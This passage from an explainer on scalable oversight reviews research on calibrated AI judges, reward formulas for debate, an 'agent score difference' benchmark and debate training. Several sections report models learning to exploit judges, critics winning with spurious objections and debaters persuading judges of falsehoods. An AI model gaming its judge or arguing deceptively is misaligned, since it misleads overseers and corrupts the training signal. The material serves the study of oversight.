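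This doesn't show that calibration produced the improvement. The comparison judge had almost twice the calibration error, yet the model trained on its scores finished only 1.3 points behind, with an interval from 0.5 points ahead to 3.1 behind. Each judge was used in only one training run, and Agnihotri and Kapoor call the comparison unresolved. Even a clear difference wouldn't have shown that calibration was the cause, because both judges received the same calibration fit. The experiment measures the combined effect of how the probability is read and the training behind it.

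The better judge also ranked answers better. When only one of the eight answers was correct, it ranked that answer first 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the other judge. In 57% of groups, the eight answers were all right or all wrong, so better ranking could not help. An answer key gives no signal for these groups, but a judge still scores the answers slightly differently, and those differences are unrelated to whether the final answers are correct.

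A direct test would train on one judge's scores with and without the Platt correction. The published fit suggests that the effect would be modest. It changes a 0.9 to 0.85 and a 0.1 to 0.06, so the gap between two such answers goes from 0.80 to 0.79. (It does change gaps in the middle of the scale more. A 0.5 becomes 0.36.)

The better judge's calibration lasted. Its average score stayed four to six points below the model's true accuracy for all 100 steps, with no sign that the model was learning to exploit its errors. Wang's judges also received Platt scaling, fitted on answers from the models they later trained, so the initial fit doesn't explain why calibration lasted here. Other differences might explain it, since this judge was about 15 times the size of the model it trained and ranked answers much better than any of Wang's. The run was also shorter and included a small penalty for drifting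 from the starting model.

### Overconfidence on hard problems

Calibration was worse on harder problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor ran a second experiment on 1,758 problems that the starting model solved at most three times in eight. The judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were, and its ECE rose to 0.11. After 50 steps, the model trained on the judge's scores got 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% for one trained on the answer key. That difference is within the noise, but the judge-trained model was also less accurate on the training problems.

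They blame the overconfidence and propose recalibrating on about 100 labelled hard answers. That may help less than they hope, because training already subtracts the average score for each problem's answers, which removes any excess those answers share. A more likely cause is the narrow gap between the scores of right and wrong answers. Right answers averaged 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, where an answer key would give 1 and 0. The reward in this experiment included partial credit for the steps before the first mistake, which raised the scores of wrong answers. A correction that lowered all the scores could leave the gap as narrow as before. The model was also still improving when training stopped, so it may just have been learning more slowly.

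In both experiments, the researchers could see how well the judge was doing because they had an answer key, which they used for logging but not as a reward. A developer without a key would need to label a new sample of the model's current answers. Detecting a large change can take few labels. For example, if 90% of the answers that a judge scores around 0.9 are correct at the start of training, labeling 100 new answers with that score would almost always reveal a fall to 75%.

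### Probability, logarithm or verdict?

A developer also has to choose how to turn the judge's confidence into a reward. Arnesen and colleagues compared four ways while training debaters against their fine-tuned judge. At each turn, a debater wrote two speeches for the same side, and the researchers ran the debate to its end after each one to find the judge's final confidence in that side, *C*₀ or *C*₁. They then trained the debater to prefer the first speech with probability

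σ(γ(*r*₀ − *r*₁)),

where *r* is the reward and γ sets how strongly a difference in reward counts. The reward was *C* itself, ln *C*, or the log-odds of *C*. The fourth method ignored the size of the difference and always preferred the speech with the higher confidence.

The three graded rewards value the same change in confidence very differently:

| Confidence after each speech | Difference in *C* | Difference in ln *C* | Difference in log-odds |
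|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| 0.90 and 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 2.40 |
| 0.01 and 0.10 | 0.09 | 2.30 | 2.40 |

Debaters trained on log-odds, ln *C* or the plain probability all beat debaters trained on binary preferences. Those trained on log-odds won 71% of their debates against the binary-trained debaters, and those trained on ln *C* won 67%. Both lost to debaters trained on the plain probability, winning 42% and 41% of those debates.

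The binary version probably did worse because it turns noise into a firm preference. If the judge's confidence is 0.60 after one speech and 0.62 after another, the target preference for the second speech is 0.53 under the probability reward (with γ = 7, the value in the final debate training) and 1 under the binary version. The plain probability may have done slightly better than the other two because it gives less weight to the ends of the scale, where judges' confidence tends to be least reliable.

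A win rate measures how well a debater persuades the judge, so these results don't show which reward produces the most truthful debaters. They also come from one round of training with a judge whose probabilities no longer clustered near 0 and 1. If they had still clustered there, the plain probability would have been much more like a binary verdict as a reward.

The choice also determines which calibration errors cancel. An error cancels with the plain probability if it adds the same amount to both confidences, with ln *C* if it multiplies both by the same factor, and with log-odds if it shifts both log-odds equally. In Platt scaling, *b* shifts both log-odds equally and the slope *a* only rescales γ, so Platt scaling would make no difference to a log-odds reward once the developer had tuned γ.

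### Does telling the truth pay?

Most debate experiments measure how often the judge reaches the right answer, or how much probability it gives that answer. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) think these scores are the wrong target. They argue that training depends on whether a model gets more reward for arguing for the truth than for arguing for a falsehood.

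Their best example is a method they call OpenTrust, in which the model chooses an answer and the judge always assigns it a probability of 1. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose which answer to defend on a sample of school mathematics problems, it chose the right one more than 90% of the time. The OpenTrust judge would therefore be more than 90% accurate and could be more accurate than a weak judge that checked every argument, even though it provides no oversight. A judge that always assigned 0.9 instead would be roughly calibrated. But either judge would reward lies as much as the truth, so training would give the model no reason to stay honest.

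This is a strong objection to plain accuracy, but a weaker one to measures of a judge in general. OpenTrust accepts all wrong answers, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. But an honest model gives few wrong answers on which to measure balanced accuracy, and those are honest mistakes, which may look quite different from lies.

Their alternative is the *agent score difference*. The researchers run the oversight method twice on each question, once with the model arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for the false one. If *p*ₜ is the probability the judge gives to the true answer in the first run, and *p*_f the probability it gives to the false answer in the second, then

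agent score difference = log *p*ₜ − log *p*_f.

If the judge assigns a probability of 0.8 to a truthful model's answer being true and 0.6 to a lying model's, the truthful model's reward is only slightly higher, by log 0.8 − log 0.6 ≈ 0.29. OpenTrust assigns a probability of 1 to both, so the difference is log 1 − log 1 = 0.

The two probabilities don't have to add up to 1, because they come from separate conversations. In a debate where identical debaters speak simultaneously, both runs produce the same transcript, so *p*_f = 1 − *p*ₜ and the measure is the log-odds that the judge gives to the truth. In a consultancy, *p*_f and 1 − *p*ₜ can differ a great deal, and the measure misses some calibration errors for the same reason that a group average does. For example, halving both probabilities from 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.4 and 0.3 leaves the measure at 0.29.

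Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, each with a plausible wrong answer that a model wrote. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and the agents were two Claude models, with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3. They used a Brier version of the score to avoid infinite values. Its published formula simplifies to 2(*p*ₜ − *p*_f), so a score of 0 means that true and false answers receive the same reward, and the maximum score is 2.

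| Method | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Judge decides alone, and the agent earns the probability of its answer | 1.24 |
| Judge reads one argument | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |

Debate did best, but only slightly better than no help. By the formula, the judge gave the right answer an average probability of about 81% alone and 85% after a debate. Consultancy did far worse than reading one argument. The researchers conclude that talking to the agent makes the judge easier to manipulate. But their consultants also had a different prompt, which made convincing the judge their only goal, so the conversation itself may not be the cause.

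They also found that in debate, agents with a higher expected score had a larger score difference, and they take this as a sign that debate will keep rewarding honesty as models improve. But the correlation between the two quantities is close to guaranteed, because the expected score assumes that an agent mostly argues for whichever answer scores higher, and in a simultaneous debate both quantities rise with the probability the judge gives to the correct answer.

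### Can a model told to lie stand in for one that has learned to?

The measure relies on models arguing for a false answer on request. As the researchers acknowledge, a model may not do this as persuasively as it could, which would make an oversight method look safer than it is. Suppose the judge gives a score of 0.3 to a model that lies on instruction, but would give 0.9 to one that had learned what convinces the judge. If truthful answers get 0.8, the score difference, measured in natural logs, is 0.98 in the test but −0.12 in real training, where lying would get the higher reward.

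Some evidence suggests that models told to lie can be unconvincing. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) told a model to give wrong answers to mathematics problems. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which means training on a judge's scores.) At first the model made unexplained leaps and sometimes revealed that it was supposed to be wrong. With further training, it ignored the instruction and solved the problems, presumably because that was the easier way to win.

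Training also searches over many wrong answers, not just the one a researcher chose in advance. The relevant *p*_f is the probability the judge gives to the most convincing falsehood the model can find. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst cases as well as the average. Repeating the measurement at several points in training, with the partly trained model as the agent, would also help, but it would still depend on that model following an instruction to argue for the wrong side.

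### What an opponent changes

The same Google DeepMind study offers the best evidence so far that debate can keep a judge useful during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics with a weaker, fixed judge. The reward was the share of eight judge votes in the model's favour. They tracked the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, the correlation between its verdicts and the truth.

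Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the judge's correlation with the truth fell, and the model's accuracy peaked and then declined. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that earned whatever share of the votes the solution lost. The judge's correlation held steady for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with an answer checker, and stayed close to its peak. This stability probably matters more than the two extra points, because without an answer key nobody can tell when to stop training.

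The model learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge chose between two solutions instead of scoring one. Comparisons had sometimes helped judges select the best of several fixed responses, but in those cases no model was adapting to the judges' preferences. A comparison removes errors that both solutions share, but the model can still exploit the judge's other preferences.

Debate needed restraints to work. Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, so the researchers capped its replies at 50 to 150 words. They believe that without some such limit, models trained through debate learn to fool the judge by default. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Both studies used mathematics, where questions have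 definite answers, so the results may not hold for questions of judgment.

Arnesen and colleagues earlier found a milder version of the same contrast in reading comprehension. Training debaters to win made their judge four points more accurate, while training consultants the same way made no clear difference. After training, debaters quoted 96% more of the story, while consultants quoted less of it and repeated themselves more.

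### Errors a judge makes every time

Random errors do relatively little harm in training. If a judge accepts a bad answer by chance, it will probably reject the next one like it, so the model gains nothing by repeating the attempt. But if the judge makes the same error every time, training rewards the model each time it repeats the bad answer. Averaging eight votes from one judge, as in the DeepMind study, reduces only the random errors.

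Carro and colleagues describe a theoretical paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), which argues that such systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that juries of different judges might reduce the risk. In a jury of three, an answer that exploits one judge's blind spot gets only a third of the votes if the other two judges don't share it. Adding judges who do share it doesn't reduce the risk.

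Carro and colleagues tested juries of three to seven language models and found much the same problem. When all the jurors were copies of one model and most held the same false belief, voting preserved the error and larger juries did no better. Discussion among jurors improved accuracy only when the jurors were diverse, and made uniform juries less accurate. The diverse juries varied both the models and their assigned personas, so either could account for the benefit. The debaters had not been trained against the jury, and a model that was might still learn arguments that persuade most jurors.
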